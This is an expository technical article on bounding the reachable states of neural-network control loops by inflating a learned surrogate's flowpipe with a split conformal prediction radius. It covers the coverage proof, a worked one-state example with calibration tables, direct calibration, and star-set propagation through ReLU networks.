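# Conformal inflation of learned surrogate reachable sets for neural control loops

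## What an inflated reachable set is and the conformal rule behind it

A neural control loop is a physical system whose control input comes from a neural network. The network computes a command from the system's current state, the command changes the state, and the changed state is the network's next input. Before engineers trust such a loop with an aircraft or a car, they need to know which states it can reach from its possible starting conditions. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains the system's possible states over a chosen period. Engineers can then check whether that set touches an obstacle or another forbidden region.

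Conformal inflation builds such a set from simulated runs. The engineer trains a simpler model, the surrogate, to predict how the loop behaves from a given start. The engineer then computes the set the surrogate can reach and enlarges it by a margin for the surrogate's errors. The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one. The bound holds with a probability the engineer chooses beforehand, such as 99.99%.

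### A hovering quadcopter

A common test case is a quadcopter that a neural network keeps hovering at a set height. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, describe its state with n = 12 numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation (roll, pitch and yaw) and angular velocity. The controller outputs three commands, one that acts on the vertical acceleration and two that turn the craft about its roll and pitch axes. The simulator adds Gaussian noise to the equations of motion and records the state every 0.05 seconds for K = 100 steps, or five seconds of flight.

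The *initial set* contains the states from which the loop may start. Here, these are all states with positions and velocities between −0.2 and 0.2 and with zero angles and angular velocities. The *initial distribution* is the probability distribution for sampling a starting state from that set, which here is uniform. A *trajectory* is the sequence of K states that follows, stacked into a single vector of nK numbers, so one quadcopter flight is a point in 1,200-dimensional space.

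The *reachable set* at a given time is the set of all states the loop can be in at that time. A *flowpipe* is a set in trajectory space meant to contain the loop's states at every step. Plotted for one component, such as altitude, a flowpipe looks like a band along the time axis, and its *width* is the band's extent at one time step. It is easy to guarantee that a very wide band contains the loop's states, but such a band is of little use because it overlaps the forbidden region even when the craft never goes there.

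### Why train a surrogate

Sound reachability tools enclose every behaviour of the loop, and their guarantee is not probabilistic. They work forward one control step at a time. From the set of current states, a tool encloses all the commands the network could output, then all the states the loop could reach under those commands according to the equations of motion. The next step starts from the resulting set. In general, these tools can only enclose the reachable set and cannot compute it exactly, because whether a neural control loop can reach a given state is undecidable, as Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) explain in *POLAR*.

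Every enclosure includes some states that the loop never visits, and the next step carries them forward. The excess grows quickly if the tool stores the states and the commands as two separate sets, because it must then allow for every pairing, including a quadcopter that is too high receiving the command meant for one that is too low. Tools such as POLAR keep track of the pairing by writing the reachable states as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the leftover error, though that interval can also grow.

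The best of these tools now succeed on the quadcopter itself, provided that the equations are known and there is no noise. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's friendly competition among four of them. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that, from an initial set twice as wide in each direction as the one above, the quadcopter settles at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the same in 3,466 seconds, after splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved it only for initial positions and velocities within 0.004 of zero, a hundredth of the required range in each of six directions.

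Results were worse on other benchmarks. On a spacecraft-docking task, CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" although the simulated runs look stable. Most of the tools could not handle a pole balancing on a cart for ten seconds with a new command every 0.02 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the enclosures looser.

Gaussian noise raises a different difficulty because it is unbounded. No bounded set contains every possible trajectory of the noisy quadcopter, so any useful flowpipe can guarantee containment only with a probability below one. For some other systems, the analyst has a simulator but no equations to propagate. Hashemi and colleagues list look-up tables, learned components and proprietary code among the causes.

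The surrogate avoids these obstacles because it is a known, noise-free function that the analyst chose to be tractable. In the 2024 version, it is a feedforward network that takes the 12 numbers of the initial state and outputs the whole predicted trajectory in one pass. Existing tools can propagate the initial set through such a network to compute the *surrogate flowpipe*, a set guaranteed to contain every trajectory that the surrogate predicts from the initial set. This guarantee does not cover the real loop, which deviates from the surrogate because training is imperfect and no function of the initial state can predict the noise.

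### Enlarging a set

The *prediction error* is the true trajectory minus the predicted one, component by component. Suppose we know an *error region*, a set that contains this error. The true trajectory is the prediction plus the error, so it must lie in the *Minkowski sum* of the surrogate flowpipe and the error region, where A ⊕ B = {a + b : a in A, b in B}. This sum is the *inflated flowpipe*.

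Suppose A is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and B is a rectangle centred on the origin that extends 0.3 to the left and right and 0.1 up and down. Then A ⊕ B is the slanted hexagon that the rectangle covers as its centre moves along the segment. The hexagon is 2 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 wide and 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 high. Likewise, the width of an inflated flowpipe in each component is the width of the surrogate's flowpipe plus the width of the error region.

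All three shapes in this picture are zonotopes. A *zonotope* is defined by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m, called its generators. It contains every point c + μ₁g₁ + … + μ_m g_m whose coefficients μ lie between −1 and 1. In the plane, one generator gives a segment, and if the generators all point in different directions, two give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. Zonotopes suit this work because computing their Minkowski sum takes almost no computation beyond adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. In the picture, the segment has centre (1, 0.5) and generator (1, 0.5), the rectangle has centre (0, 0) and generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the hexagon has centre (1, 0.5) and all three generators.

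### The split conformal rule

With Gaussian noise, no bounded error region is guaranteed to contain the next error, so conformal prediction finds one that contains it with a chosen probability. It uses a *nonconformity score*, a number that measures how badly the surrogate predicted a trajectory. A simple score is the largest absolute error in any component at any time step. The engineer simulates L fresh trajectories, the *calibration set*, and computes the score of each. The *miscoverage level* ε is the accepted probability that a new trajectory leaves the inflated flowpipe.

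Sort the calibration scores so that R(1) ≤ R(2) ≤ … ≤ R(L), and let R be the score of a new trajectory. The rule uses the rank

p = ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the L + 1 scores are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same however one reorders them, and if p is at most L, then

Pr[R ≤ R(p)] ≥ 1 − ε.

The score R(p) is the *conformal radius*, and the error region consists of all prediction errors whose score is at most R(p). For the largest-error score, this region is a cube that extends R(p) in both directions along every axis.

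The proof ranks the new score R in a pool with the L calibration scores. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes each rank from 1 to L + 1 equally likely, with probability 1/(L + 1). If R has rank p or less, at most p − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so R ≤ R(p). If R has a rank greater than p, at least p calibration scores lie below it, so R > R(p). The probability that R ≤ R(p) is therefore exactly p/(L + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because p is at least (L + 1)(1 − ε). If some scores are equal, breaking ties at random keeps the ranks equally likely. A rank of p or less still implies R ≤ R(p), so the probability is still at least p/(L + 1).

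Rounding the rank up to a whole number raises the probability only slightly. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the probability also cannot exceed 1 − ε + 1/(L + 1) when the scores have a continuous distribution. With L = 19 and ε = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest of the 19 scores bounds the new one with probability 18/20. For the hovering quadcopter, Hashemi and colleagues used L = 20,000 and ε = 0.0001. The rank is then 19,999, so the second-largest of the 20,000 scores sets the size of the error region. If the rank p exceeds L, the rule gives no finite bound, so L must be at least (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9,999 trajectories for ε = 0.0001.

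The argument holds for any surrogate accuracy and any shape of error distribution. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) note in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* that a poor surrogate therefore gives a wider interval at the same probability. The resulting flowpipe is still valid, but it may be too wide to prove anything.

The argument depends on keeping the calibration set separate from the training data. A surrogate usually fits its training trajectories better than new ones, so scores from those trajectories would tend to be too small, and the new score would land near the top of the pool more often than one time in L + 1. The word "split" refers to this separation. One part of the data trains the surrogate and fixes the score formula, and another part supplies the calibration scores. A variant without the split, full conformal prediction, trains a new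 predictor for every candidate value of the output, which is infeasible when the output is a vector of 1,200 numbers.

### Why trajectories can be exchangeable

The proof's condition applies to scores, and each score belongs to a whole trajectory, so the condition can hold even though states within one flight depend heavily on each other. For example, the altitude at step 50 is close to the altitude at step 49, and a craft that starts with a sideways drift is likely to keep some of that drift for a while.

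For each calibration trajectory, the simulator draws a new initial state from the initial distribution and new noise, independently of all other runs. Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (2023), treat each run as a single random vector. These vectors are independent and identically distributed, however strongly the components within each one depend on each other. Because the surrogate and the score are already fixed, the scores are also independent and identically distributed, and therefore exchangeable. This holds even if the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one.

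The exchangeability assumption would fail if someone flew the quadcopter once for several hours and cut the recording into five-second pieces. Each piece would begin where the last one ended, in a state that the initial distribution may never produce. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to score every time step separately and count 200 flights of 100 steps as 20,000 calibration scores.

### What the probability covers

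The probability in Pr[R ≤ R(p)] ≥ 1 − ε is taken over the new initial state, the noise along the new trajectory, and the draw of the calibration set. Statisticians call such a guarantee *marginal* because it averages over all three. It describes the outcome over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a new calibration set and one new trajectory.

Lindemann and colleagues did this for a robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors. They repeated the calibration and a single test 500 times with ε set to 0.05. The new score stayed within the bound in 96.3% of the repetitions with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Chance alone moves such a percentage by about one point over 500 repetitions, so the 94.7% does not contradict the rule. With any one calibration set, the coverage may be somewhat above or below 1 − ε, and it varies less between sets as L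 grows.

The guarantee does not extend to every initial state. Under the uniform distribution, a flight has probability 0.2⁶, or 0.000064, of starting in the corner of the quadcopter's initial set where all six positions and velocities exceed 0.12, the top fifth of their range. At ε = 0.0001, every flight from that corner could leave the inflated flowpipe without violating the guarantee. By contrast, CORA's proof for the noise-free craft holds for each initial state.

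The rule also doesn't protect against the worst disturbance. The simulator's noise rarely pushes the craft the same way for many steps in a row, but a steady wind does. Flights in such a wind may leave the flowpipe far more often than ε allows. More generally, the new trajectory has to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Robust versions of the rule relax this requirement but need a larger radius.

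### Where the method comes from

The combination of a surrogate with conformal prediction goes back to a 2022 conference paper by Xin Qin, Yuan Xia and colleagues, which they later expanded for a journal. They wanted to check requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "within two seconds the signal settles between −0.3 and 0.3 and stays there for eight seconds". Each run has a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. Qin and colleagues trained a surrogate to predict this value from the system's parameters and found the lowest and highest predictions over a region of parameters. They then widened that interval at both ends by a conformal error margin, which amounts to inflating the surrogate's reachable set in one dimension. If the widened interval is entirely above zero, the region is considered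 safe at the chosen probability. If it contains zero, the result is inconclusive, and the region has to be split and tested again.

In December 2023 Hashemi and colleagues replaced the single robustness value with the full trajectory, so the interval became a flowpipe. They computed a separate conformal bound for each component at each time step and combined them, which is wasteful when there are hundreds of bounds. The 2024 paper introduced a single score for the whole trajectory and an allowance for differences between the simulator and the real system. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) shifted and rotated the error region to match the surrogate's actual errors. It also split the large surrogate into small independent ones, each covering its own stretch of the trajectory.

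## The whole procedure on a small example

The procedure consists of nine steps.

1. Sample trajectories. Draw initial states from the initial distribution and run the simulator for K steps from each one.
2. Split the trajectories into a training set, a calibration set and a test set, so that each trajectory belongs to only one of them.
3. Train the surrogate on the training set.
4. Fix the nonconformity score, including any weights in its formula.
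5. Propagate the initial set through the surrogate to get the surrogate flowpipe.
6. Compute the score of every trajectory in the calibration set.
7. Sort the scores and take the one of rank p = ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the conformal radius.
8. Inflate the surrogate flowpipe by adding the error region to it in a Minkowski sum.
9. Test the inflated flowpipe on new trajectories and count how many leave it.

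For the hovering quadcopter, Hashemi and colleagues used 40,000 trajectories for training, 2,000 for adjusting the weights in the score, and 20,000 for calibration. Training took 124 minutes, propagation 160 seconds, and the conformal step 1.4 seconds. They then tested the flowpipe on 10,000 new flights.

Step 5 can come before or after steps 6 and 7 because it does not use their results. Steps 3 and 4 must be finished before step 6 so that they do not use the calibration set. Step 4 can reuse the training set. In PCA-DDReach, Hashemi and colleagues use the training errors to set the position, orientation and scale of the error region, then simulate a new calibration set to find its size. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) describes a version that sets the weights from an additional batch of trajectories,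 separate from the calibration set. Its surrogate represents the state in a larger set of coordinates, in which the motion is approximately linear, but the later steps are the same.

An engineer who finds the result too wide may train a better surrogate, but the final choice of surrogate then needs a new calibration set. Choosing the surrogate with the smallest radius on the old set favours one that happened to do well on those particular trajectories.

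### A loop with one state

Consider the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k). The state could be a craft's height above its target. At each step the controller halves this height, and a disturbance w(k) then moves the craft up or down by at most 0.1. The initial state is uniform on the initial set [1, 2], the disturbances are independent and uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], and the horizon is K = 2. A trajectory is therefore a pair of numbers:

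x(1) = 0.5x(0) + w(0)

x(2) = 0.25x(0) + 0.5w(0) + w(1)

Suppose that steps 1 to 3 have produced a surrogate that predicts the pair (0.45x(0) + 0.05, 0.25x(0)). Its second component is correct apart from the noise. Its first is correct for a start at 1 but 0.05 too low for a start at 2. The prediction error has the components

e(1) = 0.05(x(0) − 1) + w(0)

e(2) = 0.5w(0) + w(1)

The score is the larger of |e(1)| and |e(2)|.

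In step 5, x(0) ranges from 1 to 2, and the prediction traces the straight segment from (0.5, 0.25) to (0.95, 0.5). This segment is the surrogate flowpipe. A surrogate with hidden layers needs a propagation tool for this step, such as one based on star sets.

The calibration set has nine trajectories. The first starts at 1.1 with disturbances 0.02 and −0.05. Its next two states are 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.57 and 0.285 − 0.05 = 0.235, while the surrogate predicts 0.545 and 0.275. The errors are 0.025 and −0.04, so the score is 0.04. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

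| Draw | x(0) | w(0) | w(1) | True trajectory | Prediction | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.02 | −0.05 | (0.570, 0.235) | (0.545, 0.275) | (0.025, −0.040) | 0.040 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.06 | 0.03 | (0.540, 0.300) | (0.590, 0.300) | (−0.050, 0.000) | 0.050 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | (0.730, 0.405) | (0.635, 0.325) | (0.095, 0.080) | 0.095 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −0.03 | −0.07 | (0.670, 0.265) | (0.680, 0.350) | (−0.010, −0.085) | 0.085 |
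| 5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | −0.01 | (0.800, 0.390) | (0.725, 0.375) | (0.075, 0.015) | 0.075 |
| 6 | 1.6 | −0.09 | −0.06 | (0.710, 0.295) | (0.770, 0.400) | (−0.060, −0.105) | 0.105 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 0.01 | 0.06 | (0.860, 0.490) | (0.815, 0.425) | (0.045, 0.065) | 0.065 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.02 | (0.990, 0.515) | (0.860, 0.450) | (0.130, 0.065) | 0.130 |
| 9 | 1.9 | −0.04 | 0.09 | (0.910, 0.545) | (0.905, 0.475) | (0.005, 0.070) | 0.070 |

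The scores in increasing order are 0.040, 0.050, 0.065, 0.070, 0.075, 0.085, 0.095, 0.105 and 0.130. With ε = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the conformal radius is the eighth smallest score, 0.105, which comes from draw 6. The error region is the square in which both error components lie between −0.105 and 0.105.

Adding this square to the segment gives a slanted hexagon, which is the inflated flowpipe. Its interval for x(1) runs from 0.5 − 0.105 to 0.95 + 0.105, or [0.395, 1.055]. Its interval for x(2) runs from 0.25 − 0.105 to 0.5 + 0.105, or [0.145, 0.605].

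Step 9 checks whether new trajectories lie in the hexagon. A point can lie in the interval of every component and still be outside a slanted set, so Hashemi and colleagues solve a small linear program for each test trajectory. In this example, checking the intervals is enough because the disturbances are too small to carry a trajectory across a slanted side. A flight that starts at 1.95 and has disturbances 0.09 and 0 reaches x(1) = 1.065, so it leaves the flowpipe.

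### Why containment holds

The argument linking the error region to the flowpipe does not depend on the example. Let F be the surrogate and S a surrogate flowpipe, so that F(x) lies in S for every x in the initial set. Let E be any set in trajectory space.

*Containment theorem.* If a trajectory starts in the initial set and its prediction error lies in E, then the trajectory lies in S ⊕ E.

*Proof.* The trajectory equals F(x(0)) + e by the definition of the error. The first term lies in S because x(0) is in the initial set, and the second lies in E by assumption, so their sum lies in S ⊕ E.

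The error lies in the error region exactly when the score is at most R(p), and this happens with probability at least 1 − ε. If every trajectory starts in the initial set, the new trajectory is therefore in the inflated flowpipe with probability at least 1 − ε. If trajectories start outside it with probability η, the bound becomes 1 − ε − η.

The theorem does not require E to be a cube or centred at the origin, but it does require S to contain the predictions for all possible starts, including unsampled ones. Suppose an engineer skipped the propagation and used the lowest and highest predictions in the table, 0.545 and 0.905, as the range for x(1). Inflation would then give [0.44, 1.01]. A flight that starts at 2 with disturbances 0.05 and 0 reaches 1.05, outside that interval, although its largest error is only 0.10.

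The theorem also holds under any distribution of starting states within the initial set. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for a linear surrogate that takes both the initial state and the control inputs. If a new controller keeps its inputs within the range the paper allows for, every trajectory with a small enough score still lies in the paper's sets, though the new controller may change how often the score is small enough.

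### What the flowpipe leaves out

The disturbance in the example is bounded, so the exact reachable set is easy to find. The highest possible x(1) comes from starting at 2 with a disturbance of 0.1, and the lowest from starting at 1 with a disturbance of −0.1. The exact interval for x(1) is therefore [0.40, 1.10], and the same reasoning gives [0.10, 0.65] for x(2).

| | Inflated flowpipe | Exact reachable set |
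|---|---|---|
| x(1) | [0.395, 1.055] | [0.40, 1.10] |
| x(2) | [0.145, 0.605] | [0.10, 0.65] |

Neither the flowpipe nor the true reachable set contains the other. The flowpipe includes values of x(1) just below 0.40 that the loop can never reach, and it misses values above 1.055 that the loop can reach. If the craft hits an obstacle whenever x(1) exceeds 1.06, then 0.8% of flights would hit it, even though the flowpipe does not touch it. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows up to 20% of flights to leave the flowpipe.

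Here the flowpipe's intervals fall short by at most 0.045, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose that in one flight out of 50 a strong gust lifts the craft by one unit. The exact reachable set then has a distant second part. The radius is the eighth smallest of nine scores, so it stays near its present value if the gust occurs in at most one of the calibration flights. The probability of this is 98.7%, and the flowpipe then misses the second part entirely.

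Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, raise this objection against conformal methods, including the inflation of surrogate flowpipes. They require every reachable state to lie within some distance r of the estimated set, and every point of the estimated set to lie within r of a reachable state. They prove that, for noise-free systems, the worst-case number of samples needed grows as (1/r)ⁿ, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of state components. With 12 components, halving r can require about 4,096 times as many samples.

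Their experiments with simulated robot arms show the same trend. They measured how fast the error fell as they added randomly chosen starting states. At those rates, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for a two-joint arm, whose state has four components, and about 65 times as many for a four-joint arm, whose state has eight. Choosing the starting states adversarially, to find extreme endpoints, reduced the number of samples needed, but that number still grew with dimension.

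The conformal rule avoids this growth because its guarantee is weaker. For ε = 0.05 it needs at least 19 calibration trajectories, whether the state has one component or 12. The appropriate guarantee depends on the use. A known small rate of departures may be acceptable for a delivery drone over an empty field, but it does not establish that a dangerous state is unreachable.

A weaker guarantee can also permit smaller sets. Huang and colleagues compared their conformal sets with matrix-zonotope reachability, which encloses the behaviour of every linear model consistent with the data and a known noise bound. On a five-dimensional linear system with bounded noise, the matrix-zonotope sets were on average 2.6 times as large by volume, although both kinds of set contained all 10,000 test trajectories. The matrix-zonotope sets are larger partly because they must contain the exact reachable set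 and partly because they must allow for uncertainty about the model.

### Three parts of the width

The width of the surrogate flowpipe itself has two parts, so the width of the inflated flowpipe in one component at one time step is

width = width of the surrogate's true image + looseness of the computed enclosure + 2r.

The surrogate's true image is the set of its predictions for all starting states in the initial set. The looseness is how much wider the surrogate flowpipe is than that image. The radius for that component is r, which equals R(p) if the score is the plain largest error. If the score has weights, r can differ between components.

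In the example, the segment is the true image, so the looseness is zero. The width is 0.45 + 0 + 0.21 = 0.66 for x(1) and 0.25 + 0 + 0.21 = 0.46 for x(2).

Looseness appears when a tool ignores the dependence between values, as with the quadcopter's states and commands. Suppose a network computes the first prediction as 0.5x(0) − 0.05x(0) + 0.05, with a separate neuron for each of the first two terms. Interval arithmetic bounds the first term by [0.5, 1.0] and the second by [0.05, 0.1]. Combining these bounds pairs values from different starts and gives [0.45, 1.00] instead of [0.50, 0.95], so the looseness is 0.10. Inflating the interval by 0.105 on each side gives [0.345, 1.105], with a width of 0.55 + 0.21 = 0.76.

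That wider interval happens to contain the whole exact interval [0.40, 1.10]. The method did not ensure this, and the guaranteed probability is still 80%.

Separating the parts shows what an engineer can improve. More calibration trajectories can make the radius less dependent on chance, but they do not affect the first two parts. A more precise propagation tool removes looseness without changing the radius. A better surrogate usually reduces the radius, but noise still contributes to it. If different starts really lead to different states, the true image remains wide, and the only way to narrow it is to analyse a smaller initial set.

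### Why the Minkowski sum covers too much

Draw 8's score of 0.130 exceeds the radius, so the theorem does not apply to it, but its trajectory (0.990, 0.515) still lies in the inflated flowpipe. All nine calibration trajectories lie inside, although only eight have scores within the radius.

Draw 8 started at 1.8, where the surrogate predicts (0.860, 0.450), and the first component of that prediction is off by 0.130. But the prediction for a start at 1.9 is (0.905, 0.475), and draw 8's trajectory differs from it by only 0.085 and 0.040, both less than the radius. The Minkowski sum adds every accepted error to every prediction, regardless of where the trajectory started, so it contains draw 8.

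The conformal rule bounds the probability of a stricter event, namely that the trajectory lies in a square with sides of 0.21 around its own prediction. The flowpipe is the union of these squares over all starts. A flight can leave it through the top of the interval for x(1) only if it starts above 1.91, near the upper end of the initial set, and has a large upward disturbance. A flight from 1.5 with the same disturbance may have a score beyond the radius and still end in the middle of the flowpipe.

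The example's distributions are known, so the size of this effect can be computed by integration. With the radius fixed at 0.105, a new trajectory has a score within the radius with probability 81.6%, but it stays in the flowpipe with probability 98.5%. Only about one in 12 of the trajectories whose score exceeds the radius leaves the flowpipe.

Experiments show a similar gap, but its size varies greatly. In one test, Hashemi and colleagues increased the quadcopter's noise after calibration without correcting the radius. Only 49.64% of the new scores were within the radius, yet all 10,000 test flights stayed inside the flowpipe. In a similar test on an unstable two-dimensional oscillator, 55.73% of the scores were within the radius and 56.52% of the trajectories stayed inside the flowpipe.

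The oscillator's initial set was a square only 0.005 wide. Trajectories that start so close together have similar predictions, so a trajectory far from its own prediction is usually far from the others too. If the initial set were a single point and the surrogate flowpipe had no looseness, the two percentages would be equal. The quadcopter's initial set was 0.4 wide in six directions. Its surrogate flowpipe also came from an approximate propagation method, whereas the oscillator's came from an exact one, so looseness may explain part of the difference.

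A wide initial set does not always produce a large gap. A third system, which settles into a periodic motion, had an initial set one unit wide in both directions, yet 95.05% of the scores were within the radius and 96.31% of the trajectories were in the flowpipe.

### Scoring the distance to the flowpipe

Direct calibration, as Huang and colleagues call it, can reduce over-coverage by measuring a trajectory's distance from the surrogate flowpipe instead of from its own prediction. The prediction always lies in the flowpipe, so the distance to the flowpipe is never greater than the distance to the prediction. The direct radius is therefore the same or smaller, and the conformal rule still applies.

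In the example, each trajectory's score is its distance to the intervals [0.50, 0.95] and [0.25, 0.50]. Six of the nine trajectories lie inside both and score zero. Draws 1, 8 and 9 score 0.015, 0.040 and 0.045. The eighth smallest score is 0.040, and extending each interval by that amount at both ends gives [0.46, 0.99] for x(1) and [0.21, 0.54] for x(2). The widths fall from 0.66 and 0.46 to 0.53 and 0.33. A new trajectory lies in both intervals with probability 86.3%, much closer to the required 80% than before.

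The disadvantage appears when the starts change. If every flight starts at 2, the probability of staying inside the original flowpipe falls from 98.5% to 76.2%, because the surrogate is least accurate there. For the smaller intervals, it falls from 86.3% to 37.7%. Most calibration flights started well inside the initial set, where even a large disturbance could not carry them out of the surrogate flowpipe, so their direct scores of zero don't show what the same disturbance does to a flight from the edge.

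Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on their five-dimensional system, using Gaussian noise and a 95% target. They averaged the results over 20 calibration sets of 100 trajectories each and used a stricter rank than the one above so that the guarantee would hold for most individual calibration sets.

| | Score from prediction error | Direct calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories inside, starts as in calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% |
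| Trajectories inside, starts only at corners of the initial set | 99.98% | 62.1% |
| Volume of the set at the last step | 0.0036 | 0.00062 |

With the prediction-error score, 98.0% of scores were within the radius under the original starts and 97.7% under the corner starts. The percentage barely changed because the linear surrogate was accurate, so most of its error came from noise that did not depend on the start. Direct calibration made the set's volume almost six times smaller, equivalent to shrinking the set by about 30% in each of its five directions.

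## Choosing the surrogate and propagating the initial set

The surrogate's errors determine the conformal radius, and its size and structure determine how tightly a tool can enclose its predictions. A change that improves either the radius or the enclosure can make the other worse. Hashemi and colleagues used a different structure in each of their three papers: a one-step network applied K times in 2023, a single network for the whole trajectory in 2024, and a separate small network for each time step in 2025.

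### Predicting one step at a time

In the 2023 version, Hashemi and colleagues trained a network to predict the next state from the current one, then fed each prediction back in as the next input, so the same network can cover any horizon. Their quadcopter network had 12 inputs, three hidden layers of 20 units each, and 12 outputs, with only 1,280 weights in total.

The weakness of this structure is compounding error. Let f be one true step of the loop without noise and g the network's version of it. Suppose that g is never wrong by more than δ in a single step, and that it maps any two states to predictions at most λ times as far apart. The smallest such λ is the network's *Lipschitz constant*. If the prediction at step k is x̂ and the true state is x, the next error is

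g(x̂) − f(x) = [g(x̂) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)].

The first bracket is at most λ times the present error, and the second is at most δ. Starting from a correct initial state, the error after K steps is therefore at most

δ(1 + λ + … + λ^(K−1)) = δ(λ^K − 1)/(λ − 1),

if λ is not 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth for learned models in general. With δ = 0.001 and K = 100, the bound is 0.01 for λ = 0.9, 0.1 for λ = 1, and 2.6 for λ = 1.05.

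Errors therefore compound only mildly if the loop pulls neighbouring states together. The one-state loop from the previous section halves the height at each step. Suppose a one-step surrogate uses the rule 0.45x + 0.05. From a start at 2, it predicts 0.95 instead of 1, an error of 0.05. Applied again, it predicts 0.4775 instead of 0.5, and the error falls to 0.0225. In an unstable loop, the same surrogate's predictions would move further from the true states.

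### Predicting later states directly

The 2024 network never uses a prediction as an input, so errors cannot compound. However, Hashemi and colleagues note that training takes longer. The network is also much larger. The one they trained for the quadcopter has layer sizes [12, 200, 400, 600] and 322,400 weights.

In PCA-DDReach, the 2025 version, every small network starts from the initial state, so errors again cannot compound. Each network covered a single time step in the experiments. Hashemi and colleagues replaced the large quadcopter network with 100 networks of size [12, 24, 12], each with 576 weights, for a total of 57,600. These networks can be trained in parallel. Forecasters call this approach the direct strategy. *Beyond One-Step-Ahead Forecasting* (2014) traces it to a 1961 paper by Cox and describes it as very time-consuming compared with iterating one model.

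With separate networks, the tool computes one set for each time step, and joining these sets into a flowpipe allows every combination of their points. In the one-state example, the surrogate flowpipe was a slanted segment from (0.5, 0.25) to (0.95, 0.5). Two separate networks would give the whole rectangle between those corners, including a high first state followed by a low second one. The interval at each step stays the same, so the width does not change. The larger set matters only for requirements that link several steps, such as a limit on how far the craft may drop from one step to the next.

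Direct prediction avoids compounding error but can still be less accurate than iterating a one-step model. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, a multi-step prediction can have the larger error because the state after 100 steps can be a much more complicated function of the start than the state after one step. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this trade-off for stable linear systems by comparing the extra squared error from learning with only N data points. If the model receives the full state, iterating a one-step model has the smallest extra error as N grows, and the disadvantage of direct prediction increases with the horizon.

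Their formulas apply to a loop like the one-state example if its noise is Gaussian. Over two steps, the extra squared error is the noise variance times 2/N for the iterated model and 2.75/N for the direct model. The direct model has the larger error because it learns the second step separately, from data that already contain two steps of noise.

The ranking changes if the measurements are noisy or leave out part of the state. The latest measurement then does not determine what happens next, and a one-step model has a bias that more data cannot remove. Somalwar and colleagues prove that direct prediction has the same bias or less. The quadcopter's surrogate receives all 12 state components, which favours iteration. But a small network can only approximate the quadcopter's nonlinear motion, and the theorems do not cover that approximation error.

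### How a star set passes through a network

All three papers used NNV, a verification toolbox from Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), to compute the surrogate flowpipe. NNV represents sets of states as *star sets*. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and linear inequalities on the coefficients α₁, …, α_m. It contains every point c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities only require each coefficient to lie between −1 and 1.

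*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes how a star set passes through a layer. The layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. This step maps the star exactly to a new star with centre Wc + b, basis vectors Wv₁, …, Wv_m and the same inequalities.

The layer then applies an activation function to each unit. The surrogates use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If a unit is negative throughout the star, or never negative in it, the result is still a single star.

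Units that change sign within the star cause the difficulty. The exact method cuts the star in two where the unit equals zero, adding an inequality to each half, and then sets the unit to zero in the negative half. Every further unit that changes sign can cut each piece again, so the number of stars can grow exponentially with the number of units.

The approximate method keeps one star. For a unit with input z between l and u, it introduces a new coefficient h for the output and requires

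h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU but also includes values of h above the true output. The gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). For a unit whose input ranges from −a to a, this is a/2.

A network with two units shows the difference. Let the initial set be [1, 2] again, and let the network output h₁ − h₂, where

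h₁ = ReLU(x(0) − 1.25) and h₂ = ReLU(x(0) − 1.75).

The output is 0 for starts up to 1.25, rises to 0.5 at 1.75, and then stays there. The exact method produces three stars, one for each of these stretches. The two cuts give three pieces rather than four because no start is both below 1.25 and above 1.75. Together, the stars give the correct interval, [0, 0.5].

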